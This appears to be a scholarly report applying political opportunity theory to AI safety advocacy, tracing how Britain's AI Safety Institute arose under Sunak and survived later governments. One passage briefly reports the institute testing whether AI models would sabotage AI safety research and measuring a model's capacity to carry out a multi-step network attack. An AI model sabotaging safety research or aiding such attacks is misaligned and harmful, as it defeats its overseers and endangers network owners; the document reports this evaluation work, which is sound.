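# Political opportunity and AI safety advocacy: how access to governments opened, closed and changed, and what outlasted it

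## Political opportunity theory and the kind of movement AI safety is

Political opportunity theory is a body of work in sociology and political science about how the politics around a social movement affects its chances. People with a grievance may organise for decades and get nowhere, then win a lot in three or four years, though the grievance has hardly changed. Scholars in this tradition explain the difference by conditions the movement does not control, such as which party governs, whether the people in power are divided, and whether any of them will take up the cause. Together these conditions make up the political opportunity structure. An opportunity opens when a change makes officials more receptive to a group or its claims, and closes when they become less receptive.

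In 2023 a small network of researchers, charities and donors who feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe gained unusual access to the British and American governments. Both governments took up their concerns and set up bodies to test the most capable AI models. In 2025 a new American administration reversed much of what the network had won in Washington. The obvious explanation from political opportunity theory is that the officials changed, but this does not explain why some commitments outlasted the officials who made them. The theory also needs some adjustment to fit this network, because it comes from the study of people in a very different position.

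### From city protest to a general theory

The first explicit test concerned American cities in the summer of 1968. Eisinger (1972), in *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities*, drew a random sample of cities of 100,000 to one million inhabitants. Assistants read six months of local newspapers for the 43 cities whose papers they could get on microfilm and found 120 protests, such as marches, pickets and sit-ins, against local officials and agencies. Eisinger then asked how protest varied with the openness of city government, meaning how easily different groups could win representation and how responsive officials were to them.

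Eisinger found that protest was most frequent and most intense in cities with a mixture of open and closed features. In a thoroughly closed city, protest is dangerous or useless, and in a thoroughly open one, people have easier ways of getting what they want. In a mixed city, people can see that officials might give way, and they lose patience because change comes more slowly than they had hoped.

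Eisinger's evidence is thin by later standards, with fewer than three protests per city. Because he had no figures over time, his claim about governments that are opening up rests on comparing different cities in a single season. Later writers have also misdescribed the study. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer 2004), an otherwise careful review of the field, calls it a study of riots. Eisinger deliberately left riots out because protesters use an unspoken threat of disorder, while rioters carry out the threat and suffer the consequences.

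Eisinger published a journal version in 1973, and others soon applied the idea beyond cities. In 1978 the historical sociologist Charles Tilly applied it to whole nations over long periods, and to other forms of action besides protest. People with a claim choose among the forms of action that their time and place offer, from petitions to strikes to violence, and opportunity affects which they choose. Tilly called this range a "repertoire of contention". He kept the curve, in which, as Meyer summarises it, people protest when the authorities tolerate them enough for them to organise but don't give them the kind of access that would make protest a waste of effort. Tilly later traced the same curve through nearly a century of British history, in which popular politics moved into parties and elections as Parliament became more democratic.

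Doug McAdam's 1982 study of the American civil rights movement gave the theory its model case. It followed black activism over forty years and attributed the timing of its breakthrough partly to changes that nobody had made for the movement's sake. The cotton economy of the South collapsed, black families moved to northern cities where their votes counted, and lynchings became rarer, so organising was less dangerous and politicians had more reason to listen. Official support followed when the Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson later spoke up for civil rights and gave some protection to the people working for them.

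Openings of this kind don't produce a movement by themselves. In McAdam's model, the community must also already be organised, and its members must go through what he called cognitive liberation, in which people who had put up with their situation come to feel that it is unjust and that they can change it by acting together. The *Brown* ruling contributed to this shift, as well as changing the law, by showing black Americans that the highest court was on their side. The movement later declined as much the same conditions worsened. Activists fell out over aims and tactics, riots lost them sympathy, and a federal government short of money had less to give.

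McAdam's account covers one country over time. In 1986, Herbert Kitschelt compared movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, which had roughly the same goals but different degrees of success. Kitschelt sorted the four states by two properties. The first is input, or how open the state is to demands from outside. This determines a movement's tactics, because activists use official channels unless they have none, in which case they turn to confrontation. The second is output, the state's ability to carry out policy, which determines what a movement can achieve.

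Kriesi's *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements* reworked this scheme, observing that the same arrangements tend to determine both how open a state is and how well it can act. A federal state with separate branches of government and a fragmented administration offers many points of access, but for the same reasons it has trouble imposing decisions. A centralised state is harder to enter and better at getting things done. Kriesi concluded that challengers can block policies they dislike in a weak state, but that winning a new policy is hard everywhere. A strong state can deliver a new policy but can as easily refuse it, while a weak state may agree to one and then fail to carry it out.

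The United States is one of Kriesi's standard examples of a state with many points of access. Britain was not among the countries Kriesi compared, but it has the central cabinet government that Kriesi counts as strong. If the scheme is right, an ally at the top of the British government could do a lot for advocates quickly, but advocates who lost that ally would have few other places to go. In the United States, a group that loses access to the White House can still try Congress, the courts and fifty state governments.

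### What counts as an opportunity

The political scientist Sidney Tarrow gives the best-known general statement of the theory in *Power in Movement*. He defines an opportunity as a "consistent – but not necessarily formal or permanent" feature of the political environment that encourages people to act together by changing what they expect to come of it. Of the four kinds the 2011 edition singles out, one is wider access, which gives new groups some way of taking part. Another is a shift in political alignments. Kennedy won by a tiny margin as black voters were moving to northern cities, and his administration went from delay to action on civil rights. A third is a split among elites, in which the losing side may look for outside support, as happened in Spain and Brazil when hard-liners and soft-liners fell out in the last years of dictatorship.

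The fourth feature, and the one most relevant to AI safety, is influential allies, also called elite allies. These are people with power inside government or another leading institution who back a group's claims. They can speak for a group where it has no voice, protect it from repression or negotiate for it. Tarrow cites research on American farm workers, whose union succeeded in the 1960s with outside supporters that their predecessors in the 1940s had lacked.

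Strikes in the 1930s show how a sympathetic government can help a movement. Workers usually strike less in a depression, because employers can easily replace them. French and American workers nevertheless struck on an unprecedented scale, while British workers stayed mostly quiet and the Nazis crushed the German unions. Tarrow attributes the French and American strikes to the countries' governments rather than to greater anger or better organisation. The Popular Front, from 1936, and Roosevelt's New Deal administration, from 1933, were reluctant to help employers put strikes down.

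Tarrow distinguishes threat from opportunity. Following Jack Goldstone and Tilly, he defines threat as the costs a group expects from acting or from failing to act. Threat can move people to act even when their prospects are poor, and Tarrow cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's finding that people treat possible losses differently from possible gains. AI safety advocates base their whole case on the harm they expect from doing nothing. But Tarrow then restricts the term to the power and will of the state and others to suppress dissent, and in that sense the advocates of 2023 faced hardly any threat. They feared a technology and hoped the government would deal with the danger.

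People also have to notice an opportunity before they can act on it. Tarrow's *National Politics and Collective Action* (1988) listed as an unsolved problem whether opportunities are facts about the world or perceptions of it. By 2011 Tarrow argued that nobody mobilises around an opening they cannot see. Before 1989, Eastern Europeans had little idea how weak their governments were, and they mostly did not protest. People can also mistake an apparent opening for a real one, as Chinese critics did when they spoke out during Mao's "Hundred Flowers" campaign, which the authorities used to identify them.

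Tarrow calls even real openings "fickle friends". Because they come from outside the group, they pass easily to its allies, then to its opponents, and finally to officials with their own aims. Tarrow adds that people in power seldom make reforms against their own interests, and that reform is most likely when outside pressure gives some of them a reason to advance policies and careers they already wanted to advance. A group that owes its influence to such people may lose it without making a mistake.

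One group's success can encourage others and set off what Tarrow calls a cycle of contention, a period of heightened conflict that spreads across society and then subsides. The first groups to act, the "early risers", are well placed to use an opening, and they show others that the authorities are vulnerable. Others imitate them, including people with fewer resources, and opponents organise in response. Then participants tire. Moderates tend to leave first, so those who remain are more militant as a group. The movement splits as some members join parties, lobbies and official committees while others turn to violence. Governments often hasten the split by making concessions to one side and repressing the other. Tarrow observes that cycles begin in similar ways but vary widely in how they end.

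Political opportunity theory explains how movements begin better than how they decline. *Disentangling Protest Cycles* (Jung 2010) used a statistical method that models the timing of events to study protests by the "new social movements" of Western Europe, the environmental, peace and similar movements that grew from the 1970s on. It found that political opportunity made a difference only in the first phase. The decline came from a combination of changes inside the movements, as they were absorbed into ordinary institutions and their protests grew more violent. This result does not transfer directly to AI safety, because Jung counted protests, and AI safety advocates in 2023 did little protesting and were not part of a general wave of unrest. But it gives reason to doubt that whatever gave advocates access to government must also explain what happened to them afterward.

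### Does the theory explain too much?

The most damaging criticism concerns the theory's central concept. Goodwin and Jasper (1999) argue in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine* that if an opportunity is anything that helps people act together, it is trivially true that movements need opportunities, but if it is a short list of political conditions, the claim is false of many movements. McAdam proposed a short list close to Tarrow's, with declining repression in place of one of the four items. Goodwin and Jasper point out that other contributors to the same book had to add items to explain the movements they studied. One study of the American peace movement of the 1980s even counted President Reagan's preoccupation with Central America as an opportunity, although the movement was protesting against it.

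They also give a counterexample from McAdam. The gay rights movement took off after the Stonewall riot of June 1969, when political opportunity was, if anything, shrinking. Richard Nixon had taken office a few months earlier, ending a long period of liberal dominance.

Their other complaint is that the word "structure" lumps together different kinds of things. They sort the political environment by how long each part lasts and whether a movement can influence it. Constitutions and electoral systems last, and movements can seldom change them. Accidents, scandals and shifts of alliance among the powerful are brief, and movements rarely control those either. Laws, court decisions and administrative procedures last once they are made, and movements can often influence them. This distinction is probably the article's most useful point for anyone asking what survives a change of government. An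 alliance with a minister is a short-lived condition that outsiders did not create and cannot renew. Advocates who want something to outlive it have to use it, while it lasts, to secure something durable that they can influence, such as a law or an administrative procedure.

Case-by-case tests support much of the criticism. Meyer describes an exercise in which Goodwin had a team of scholars search a hundred books on particular movements for four kinds of opportunity. They found at least one kind in 59 of the books. Wider access, the kind most central to the theory, appeared mainly in undemocratic countries, though the theorists had mostly studied democracies. The exercise had faults, since the readers often disagreed over how to code a case, and some of the books dealt with artistic movements that made no political demands.

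A later version, *Are Protestors Opportunists?*, covers fifty cases. It is the concluding chapter of *Contention in Context*, a collection that Goodwin and Jasper edited for Stanford University Press, and its appendix lists the analysts' verdict on each case. Elite allies and divisions within the elite were each important to the rise of 24 of the fifty movements. Wider access mattered in eight cases and declining repression in seven. None of the four factors mattered in 19 cases, including the American movements against the Vietnam War and nuclear power, the animal rights movement and the Central America peace movement. These movements had many educated members with secure political rights, and AI safety advocates have more in common with them than with black Southerners in 1955. But the verdicts are about why movements arose, and allies may well matter more to what a movement achieves.

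Statistical tests offer some support for that. Meyer tabulates eleven studies that set political opportunity against rival explanations. By his coding, five supported the theory, four went against it and two were mixed. One of the favourable studies looked at policy results and found that homeless people's groups in American cities had more influence where they had sympathetic allies. One of the unfavourable studies looked at protest by the homeless, which hardship and resources explained better than opportunity did. Other differences between the studies could explain the contrast, but it suggests that allies who do little to increase protest can still do a lot to help a group influence city policy.

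Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, pursued this point using the civil rights movement from 1955 to 1985. For each year they had the number of protests, the number of new civil rights organisations, and federal spending on the Commission on Civil Rights as their measure of policy. They split the possible causes into two groups. General opportunity concerns the whole political system, such as the president's party or the number of close elections to Congress. Issue-specific opportunity is openness to one group or subject, which they measured with indicators such as black voter registration, the number of black members of Congress and any favourable mention of civil rights in the president's annual address.

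They also tried two models of how an opportunity works. In what they called the structural model, a formal change helps the movement whether or not anyone notices it, so they compared conditions and results in the same year. In the signal model, activists respond to visible cues, so they took most of the cues from the year before to allow people time to react.

Protest followed issue-specific conditions more closely than general ones, but in a direction that is awkward for the theory. It fell as federal spending on civil rights rose, and each additional black member of Congress was associated with about 15 per cent less protest. Gains inside the institutions apparently drew effort away from the streets, as Eisinger's curve would predict. The commission's budget was larger after the civil rights laws of the mid-1960s and rose in response to protest. It was also about $1.2 million a year larger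 under Democratic presidents, against an average of about $7.8 million in 1982 dollars. None of the signals had a detectable effect on the budget. In the structural model, a Democrat in the White House was the only condition that helped on all three outcomes.

Thirty-one yearly observations are few for models with as many as nine variables, and the results come from a single movement. *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997* (Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone, 2003) followed the same movement for fifty years and found evidence that divided government, a general condition that Meyer and Minkoff had left out, created openings. The distinction between general and issue-specific opportunity still holds, and it matters for AI. A change of ruling party is a general event, but whether it ends a particular channel of access depends on whether the new officials care about the subject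 and what they think of the people who were there before them.

Meyer and Minkoff concluded that one must always ask what an opportunity is an opportunity for. William Gamson's *The Strategy of Protest* (1975), a study of 53 challenging groups in American history, had already supplied the two usual measures of what a group obtains. The first is acceptance, which means that those in power recognise the group as a legitimate voice for its concerns. The second is new advantages, which means that the group gets the policy it asked for. Gamson called it co-optation when a group wins recognition without the policy, and pre-emption when officials grant the policy without recognising the group.

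Tarrow also reports from the same research that groups with allies inside the political system succeeded far more often. The most successful groups sought access ahead of immediate benefits, because access creates later opportunities. Poland's Solidarity did this in 1980 and 1981, when it insisted on the recognition of trade union rights over quicker gains. Kriesi also distinguishes between winning something new and stopping something unwelcome, a difference that Gamson's pair tends to obscure. A movement that has lost its allies in government may still be able to stop something unwelcome.

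### Advocates who had no need to protest

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that press governments to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, above all the loss of human control over AI systems and the use of AI to kill on a large scale. They were few when governments began to listen. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, most of them in technical research. Many advocates came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good. Much of the funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford, did policy research. The Future of Life Institute organised the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month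 pause in training the most powerful models. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, gave the cause a credibility that no charity could have. The advocates disagreed about how large the danger was and what to do about it, and some people who shared their worries worked at the companies building the models.

AI safety advocacy does not look like the movements from which sociologists built the theory. McAdam defined social movements as organised efforts by "excluded groups" that go outside normal political channels. Goodwin and Jasper object that this definition leaves out most middle-class movements. They argue that people with full citizenship rights do not have to wait for repression to ease before they act. AI safety advocates had rights, degrees and donors, and they worked by writing papers, briefing officials and helping sympathetic experts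 into government posts. They were at the open end of Eisinger's curve, where protest is not worth the trouble. Measuring the movement by its protests in 2023 would have made it look almost inactive.

Meyer's account keeps the theory while allowing for people like these. Marginal groups, such as ethnic minorities, may need a political opening before they protest, while established ones, such as the mostly middle-class environmental and peace movements, may need to lose access first. Meyer's research on the American movement against nuclear weapons found that activists reached the widest public when government policy looked most hostile and they seemed unable to influence it from inside. They were quietest when a president embraced their aims and the State Department contained visible supporters of arms control. The same change can therefore reduce a group's influence and increase its activity,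 and AI safety advocates' turn to public campaigning after 2024 is at least consistent with that.

A group with ready access to government has a weakness that the movements political opportunity theory usually studies do not. Goodwin and Jasper quote a warning from Kriesi that an organisation with powerful allies gains resources but may lose its independence, and that a settled working relationship with the authorities can limit its capacity to mobilise people. Civil rights leaders who lost an ally in Washington still had congregations and voters, whereas the AI safety advocates of 2023 had expertise and money but hardly any members.

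Two other lines of research come closer to describing them. John McCarthy and Mark Wolfson, writing in 1992 about American groups against drunk driving, distinguished consensus movements from conflict movements. A consensus movement has goals that most people in a community support, and it meets little or no organised opposition. It can therefore use the institutions that a conflict movement has to fight, and officials and police will help spread its message.

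AI safety was like this for some months in 2023. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined Hinton, Bengio and many others in signing a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But signing it committed nobody to any particular law, and it is much easier to agree on a danger than on who should bear the burden of preventing it. AI safety also lacked the volunteers that the campaigns against drunk driving had in towns across the country. Still, the comparison suggests that a movement that has relied on having no opponents is badly prepared for them when they arrive.

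The other line of work comes from the study of international relations. Peter Haas, also in 1992, described epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. They can gain influence when officials face a technical question that they do not understand and cannot put off. The officials ask for advice, the experts define the problem for them, and some of the experts take posts in the agencies that deal with it. Haas had earlier explained Mediterranean pollution control in this way, crediting the influence of ecologists and like-minded officials in the governments around the sea.

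Haas's account fits the briefing of ministers in 2023 rather well. It also helps explain persistence, which Tarrow's four dimensions do not, since experts in permanent posts may stay on after the politician who called them in has gone. An important difference is that Haas's experts could claim to speak for the settled knowledge of their field, whereas prominent AI researchers publicly disputed whether catastrophic risk was real. New officials who disliked the advice they inherited could easily find other experts who disagreed with it.

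Depending on the theory, influence might survive in law, in a staff of experts, or in the number of people with a stake in keeping what the advocates won. Asking the same five questions about each case can help to tell these possibilities apart.

1. Who let the advocates in? The answer may be one politician with a personal interest, a party, a civil service department or a legislature, and it bears on whether the opening was general or specific to AI.

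2. What did they obtain? Gamson's two measures apply. A seat at a summit is acceptance, and a rule that companies must follow is a new advantage.

3. In what legal form did they obtain it? A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court can enforce. An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it alone. A statute stands until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down.

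4. Who else came to depend on it? Companies may find a government testing body useful, other agencies may want its staff, and foreign governments may have modelled their own institutions on it. Such people can defend an arrangement without caring much about the reasons for which the advocates wanted it.

5. What happened when the officials changed? Only this question separates a commitment that was durable from one that nobody had yet tried to undo, and it has an answer only where the officials have in fact gone.

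## Britain: Rishi Sunak's turn to AI safety and the institute that outlived his government

The British government took up AI safety quickly, led by the prime minister. Rishi Sunak took office in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By November 2023 he had hosted the first international summit on AI safety and founded the first government body for testing advanced AI models. Voters removed his party from office eight months later. The testing body still operates under a new name and with more staff, and is now under its third prime minister.

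### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

Little in earlier British policy pointed this way. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe years in which ministers saw AI mainly as a source of economic growth, while legislators worried about bias and privacy. A House of Lords committee considered "superintelligent machines" in 2018 and judged the real risks "far more mundane". In July 2022 the government asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". (Ritchie and colleagues wrote their history at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which belongs to the network that later gained access, so they have no reason to play down the influence of its arguments.)

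Sunak began with the same approach. On 29 March 2023 his government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, on regulating AI. Existing regulators would apply five general principles, such as fairness and transparency, in their own fields, but would have no legal duty to do so until Parliament found time to impose one (Seger 2024, *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024*). On foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, ministers wrote that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action". In April they announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the team that had secured Britain's Covid vaccines. Its purpose was mainly industrial. Ministers wanted Britain to have its own AI capabilities and people to adopt them, though they also spoke of safety and reliability.

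A week before the white paper, the Future of Life Institute had published a letter calling for a six-month pause, and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell had signed it. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited the letter in the Commons and argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones called the government's plan "toothless exhortation". Another signatory of the letter, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, published an essay in the *Financial Times* in April against the race to build what he called God-like AI. "We are not powerless to slow down this race", he wrote.

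On 24 May, eight weeks after the white paper, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to the government's statement, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Ritchie and colleagues, drawing on press reports, add that the company heads argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Three years later Sunak recalled the meeting in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), saying that the pace of development "was surprising even to them".

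Six days after the meeting the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released the one-sentence statement on extinction that all three company heads signed. Hinton, another signatory, had just left Google so that he could speak freely. In June Sunak announced that Britain would hold the summit that autumn. His government put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce and focused it on the dangers of the most capable models. That month the AI Council, a committee of independent experts that had advised ministers since 2019, met for the last time.

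Because the taskforce already had its £100 million, nobody had to persuade the Treasury to pay for a new safety body. Sunak could redirect money he had already promised for something else.

On 26 October Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, told an audience at the Royal Society that he was "unashamedly optimistic" about technology, and announced an AI Safety Institute. He said that only the companies were testing the most powerful models, and that the country should not let them mark their own homework. He also said Britain would "not rush to regulate". The government published three papers on the risks at the same time, one of which drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023). The summit opened on 1 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The taskforce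 then became the institute.

A handful of people did most of the work in between. Henry de Zoete, the prime minister's adviser on AI, led Britain's approach to the summit and the creation of the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, led the preparations for the summit. Oliver Ilott, a senior official in the prime minister's private office, became the institute's founding director. Nate Burnikell, a civil servant who had worked on the response to Covid, was the taskforce's head of safety. They came from government and business. Hogarth was the closest to an advocate among them, and he had also invested early in Anthropic, one of the companies he now had to scrutinise. He sold his stake after he joined.

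### Who opened the door?

The advocates had influential allies, one of whom mattered most. This is the only one of Tarrow's four kinds of opening that clearly fits these events. Access did widen, but by invitation and for a small number of people. Voters had nothing to do with it. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the think tank Institute for Government, thought the summit "hardly likely to be a significant vote-winner". The parties were not divided over AI in a way that let advocates play one against another, since Collins, Clement-Jones and Labour's technology spokesman Peter Kyle all criticised the government for doing too little.

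Sunak had his own reasons to take up AI safety. Gill observed that he had perhaps less than a year left in office and many troubles at home, and might have concluded that AI was his best chance of a lasting legacy. Gill added that Sunak should also be taken at his word when he said the subject mattered. He had a national motive too, since Britain had left the European Union and needed a use for its freedom. He spoke of making the country "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". No party had made the subject its own, so he did not have to take it from anyone. Sunak is a fairly good example of Tarrow's observation that people in power take up reforms that advance policies and careers they already care about.

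A less flattering reading for the advocates is that the companies created the political opening. The order of events gives this some support, since the extinction statement came after the Downing Street meeting and so cannot have prompted it. The New York Times traces the institute to that meeting, and Ritchie and colleagues write that the company heads used it to urge a summit, although the Lords committee had proposed something similar in 2018. Britain's next steps also suited the companies, which gained a government partner that tested their models with their consent and did not face the pause, certification or liability rules that the Future of Life Institute's letter had demanded.

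Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day at Bletchley. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he reported that some people thought the big American companies were calling for regulation because it would keep out smaller rivals. Martin accepted the danger but thought the government had balanced these concerns reasonably well, since it could make no progress without the firms that were spending billions on the technology.

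The capture reading has two problems. Light regulation was already the government's policy in March, before the company heads came to Downing Street, so their influence is not needed to explain why no law followed. Hogarth would also have been an odd choice for the companies to want in charge, since he had just published an attack on what they were doing. Most likely, the company heads made the danger credible to a prime minister who admired their industry, using arguments that advocates had been making for a decade. By Gamson's two measures, the advocates won acceptance and a new public body, but no rules.

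Critics at the time complained about the summit's "narrow cast list and a doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks", as Gill put it. Martin shared part of this worry. He argued that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, while neglecting the ordinary software flaws that criminals and spies used to steal data every day. The official programme included sessions on bias, crime and elections, but its main subjects were misuse by hostile groups and loss of control.

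The critics look less convincing on the risks three years later. In 2023 people could only forecast that AI would make serious cyberattacks much easier, but by the spring of 2026 ministers were writing to company boards about it. The critics' complaint about the guest list has held up better. Sunak consulted people concerned with catastrophe, and when a later government narrowed the institute's work, it dropped the subjects that mattered most to the people who had been left out.

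### The law that Labour promised

After the summit, Labour's Kyle called Sunak an "inaction man" who warned of threats to the nation and then declined to act. In February 2024 the Conservatives accepted that every country would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable models, but not yet. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election went further and promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

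Labour won and repeated the promise in the King's Speech, the annual statement of the government's plans for legislation, but introduced no bill in the months that followed. In January 2025 Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". When he left office in July 2026, the promised law had not been passed.

Advocates still had an ally in power. Kyle, who had demanded binding rules in opposition, became the minister responsible for introducing them, in a government with a large majority. Once in office, he spoke of dealing with companies that were "outspending our entire British state", and of the humility and statecraft that this required. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing foreign investment, particularly from America. Labour had promised the fastest sustained growth in the G7 and had restricted its own options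 on tax and borrowing, so it was counting on AI to raise productivity and make public services cheaper. Britain is also a fairly small market, and a company that disliked its rules might stop selling there. Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 made it riskier to annoy American firms.

Kriesi's scheme allows for this outcome, since a strong central government can refuse a policy as easily as deliver it. In Britain, very little happens on a subject like AI safety unless the people around the prime minister want it, which explains both why Sunak's institute was created and why Labour has not passed an AI law.

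Pressure for a law continued. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), published on LabourList, a site for Labour supporters, argued that AI companies were racing to build machines that even they did not know how to control. By then people inside the governing party were making this argument, but the government could listen without acting on it.

### From safety to security

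In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Sunak had said that the institute would look at everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. The government now said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. Startups Magazine reported that the institute would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. Ritchie and colleagues suspect that the government wanted to sound more like Washington, where the word "safety" had become toxic to many conservatives, and they judge that the institute's basic aims did not change.

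The institute's publications since then largely bear them out. The AI Security Institute lists its subjects as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and "risks from autonomous systems", which now includes loss of control. In April 2026 it reported on tests of whether AI models would sabotage research into AI safety. It also kept studying how chatbots change people's opinions, which falls largely outside security in the narrow sense. The institute continued to work on the advocates' central worry after the change of name, and the main loss was its work on discrimination.

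The institute's leadership changed in the same direction. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported in 2025 that Adam Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, would take over from Ilott, whom the government had promoted to run AI policy across the technology department. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became Starmer's adviser on AI and kept that job. Leung had earlier helped to found the Centre for the Governance of AI and had worked at OpenAI, so Starmer's adviser had experience with both the advocates and the companies.

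The institute's funding grew, but ministers have tended to announce it in multi-year sums, so its yearly budget is hard to work out. The taskforce's original £100 million far exceeded what its American and European equivalents received. Labour's chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged another £240 million in June 2025, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. By May 2026 The New York Times put the total backing at £360 million, and the American counterpart's funding for that year at about $10 million. Staff figures are less clear. The newspaper counted roughly 100 employees, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, an announcement about a strategist leaving the institute, described growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" over two years. The smaller number may cover only researchers. Most researchers can earn no more than £145,000 a year, and many turned down far larger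 sums from AI companies to take what some call a "tour of duty" in government.

The institute's most prominent work came in April 2026. Anthropic had withheld a model called Mythos from the public for fear that people would use it to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States given access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. As Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* noted, the researchers gave the model access and explicit instructions under controlled conditions, so the tests measured what it could do for an attacker, not what it would do without such instructions. The institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete one of its exercises, a 32-step attack on a corporate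 network, much more quickly than the roughly 20 hours a skilled person would need.

Ministers used the results almost at once. In *AI cyber threats* (2026), a letter to business leaders, technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis warned that AI models were becoming able to do work that had once needed rare expertise. Jarvis mentioned the Mythos test again in a speech to the security industry. Kendall told reporters that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

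### Secure in its funding, weak in law

No Act of Parliament set the institute up or gives it powers. It began as a directorate inside a ministry, and ministers can rename, move or close a directorate by their own decision. When Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute since its creation. His government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Institute for Government warned that moving responsibilities would create uncertainty and a loss of focus. Four months later the institute's website still listed it under the abolished department.

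The institute has no regulatory authority, which matters more in its dealings with companies. Its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models, and it sees a model only when the developer agrees to show it. In September 2026, five months after the Mythos test, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report in Parliament. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports Burnham's reply, in which he agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep the country safe.

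One argument against turning the institute into a regulator, reported by Ritchie and colleagues, is that companies cooperate more freely with researchers than with an inspector who could punish them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had praised the institute for moving "as quickly as a tech startup" when the company handed over a model. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes an organisation in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. A separate regulator would avoid the problem, but setting one up would require a law that no British government has written.

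Because its legal footing is so weak, the institute owes its survival to people who found it useful or helped build it. The same people reappeared under different governments. Labour asked Clifford to draw up its plan for AI and kept the institute's testing work in it. In March 2026 it hired de Zoete as an adviser, which was surprising because he had been digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, calls him "once a key ally" of leading figures in the Conservative administration. In August the institute made de Zoete its director, with Burnikell, the former head of safety in the 2023 taskforce, as chief strategy officer (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). Haas's theory of expert networks predicts this, since it attributes influence to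 the officials who stay.

The institute's staff alone would probably not have kept it going under a government short of money. The security services gave ministers a reason to fund it that did not depend on believing AI could cause human extinction. An interior ministry or a bank can want to know how well an AI model breaks into networks without having any view on superintelligence. The turn to security, which looked in February 2025 like a retreat from the advocates' cause, gave the institute new users inside the state.

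The institute's survival is weaker evidence of durability than it looks, because no British government has tried to close it. The Conservatives founded it, Labour wanted it to do more, and the Liberal Democrats complained when a company withheld a model from it. The 2024 election was a general change in Meyer and Minkoff's sense, a change of ruling party, but the opening on AI survived largely intact because the incoming ministers also cared about the subject. The institute has no statutory basis, and it is unknown what a hostile British minister could do to it. The American institute, founded at the same time, did face a hostile administration.

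People who move between government and the AI companies kept Sunak's project going, but their moves also feed suspicions of industry capture. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which wrote *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), complained that Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, which spends public money on AI research.

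### Burnham and the pending bill

Burnham brought AI closer to the centre of government than Starmer had. In July 2026 he made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister to attend Cabinet. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Its four aims are that people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, that developers disclose risks and report incidents, that independent experts can check them, and that AI serves the public good and stays out of the wrong hands. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

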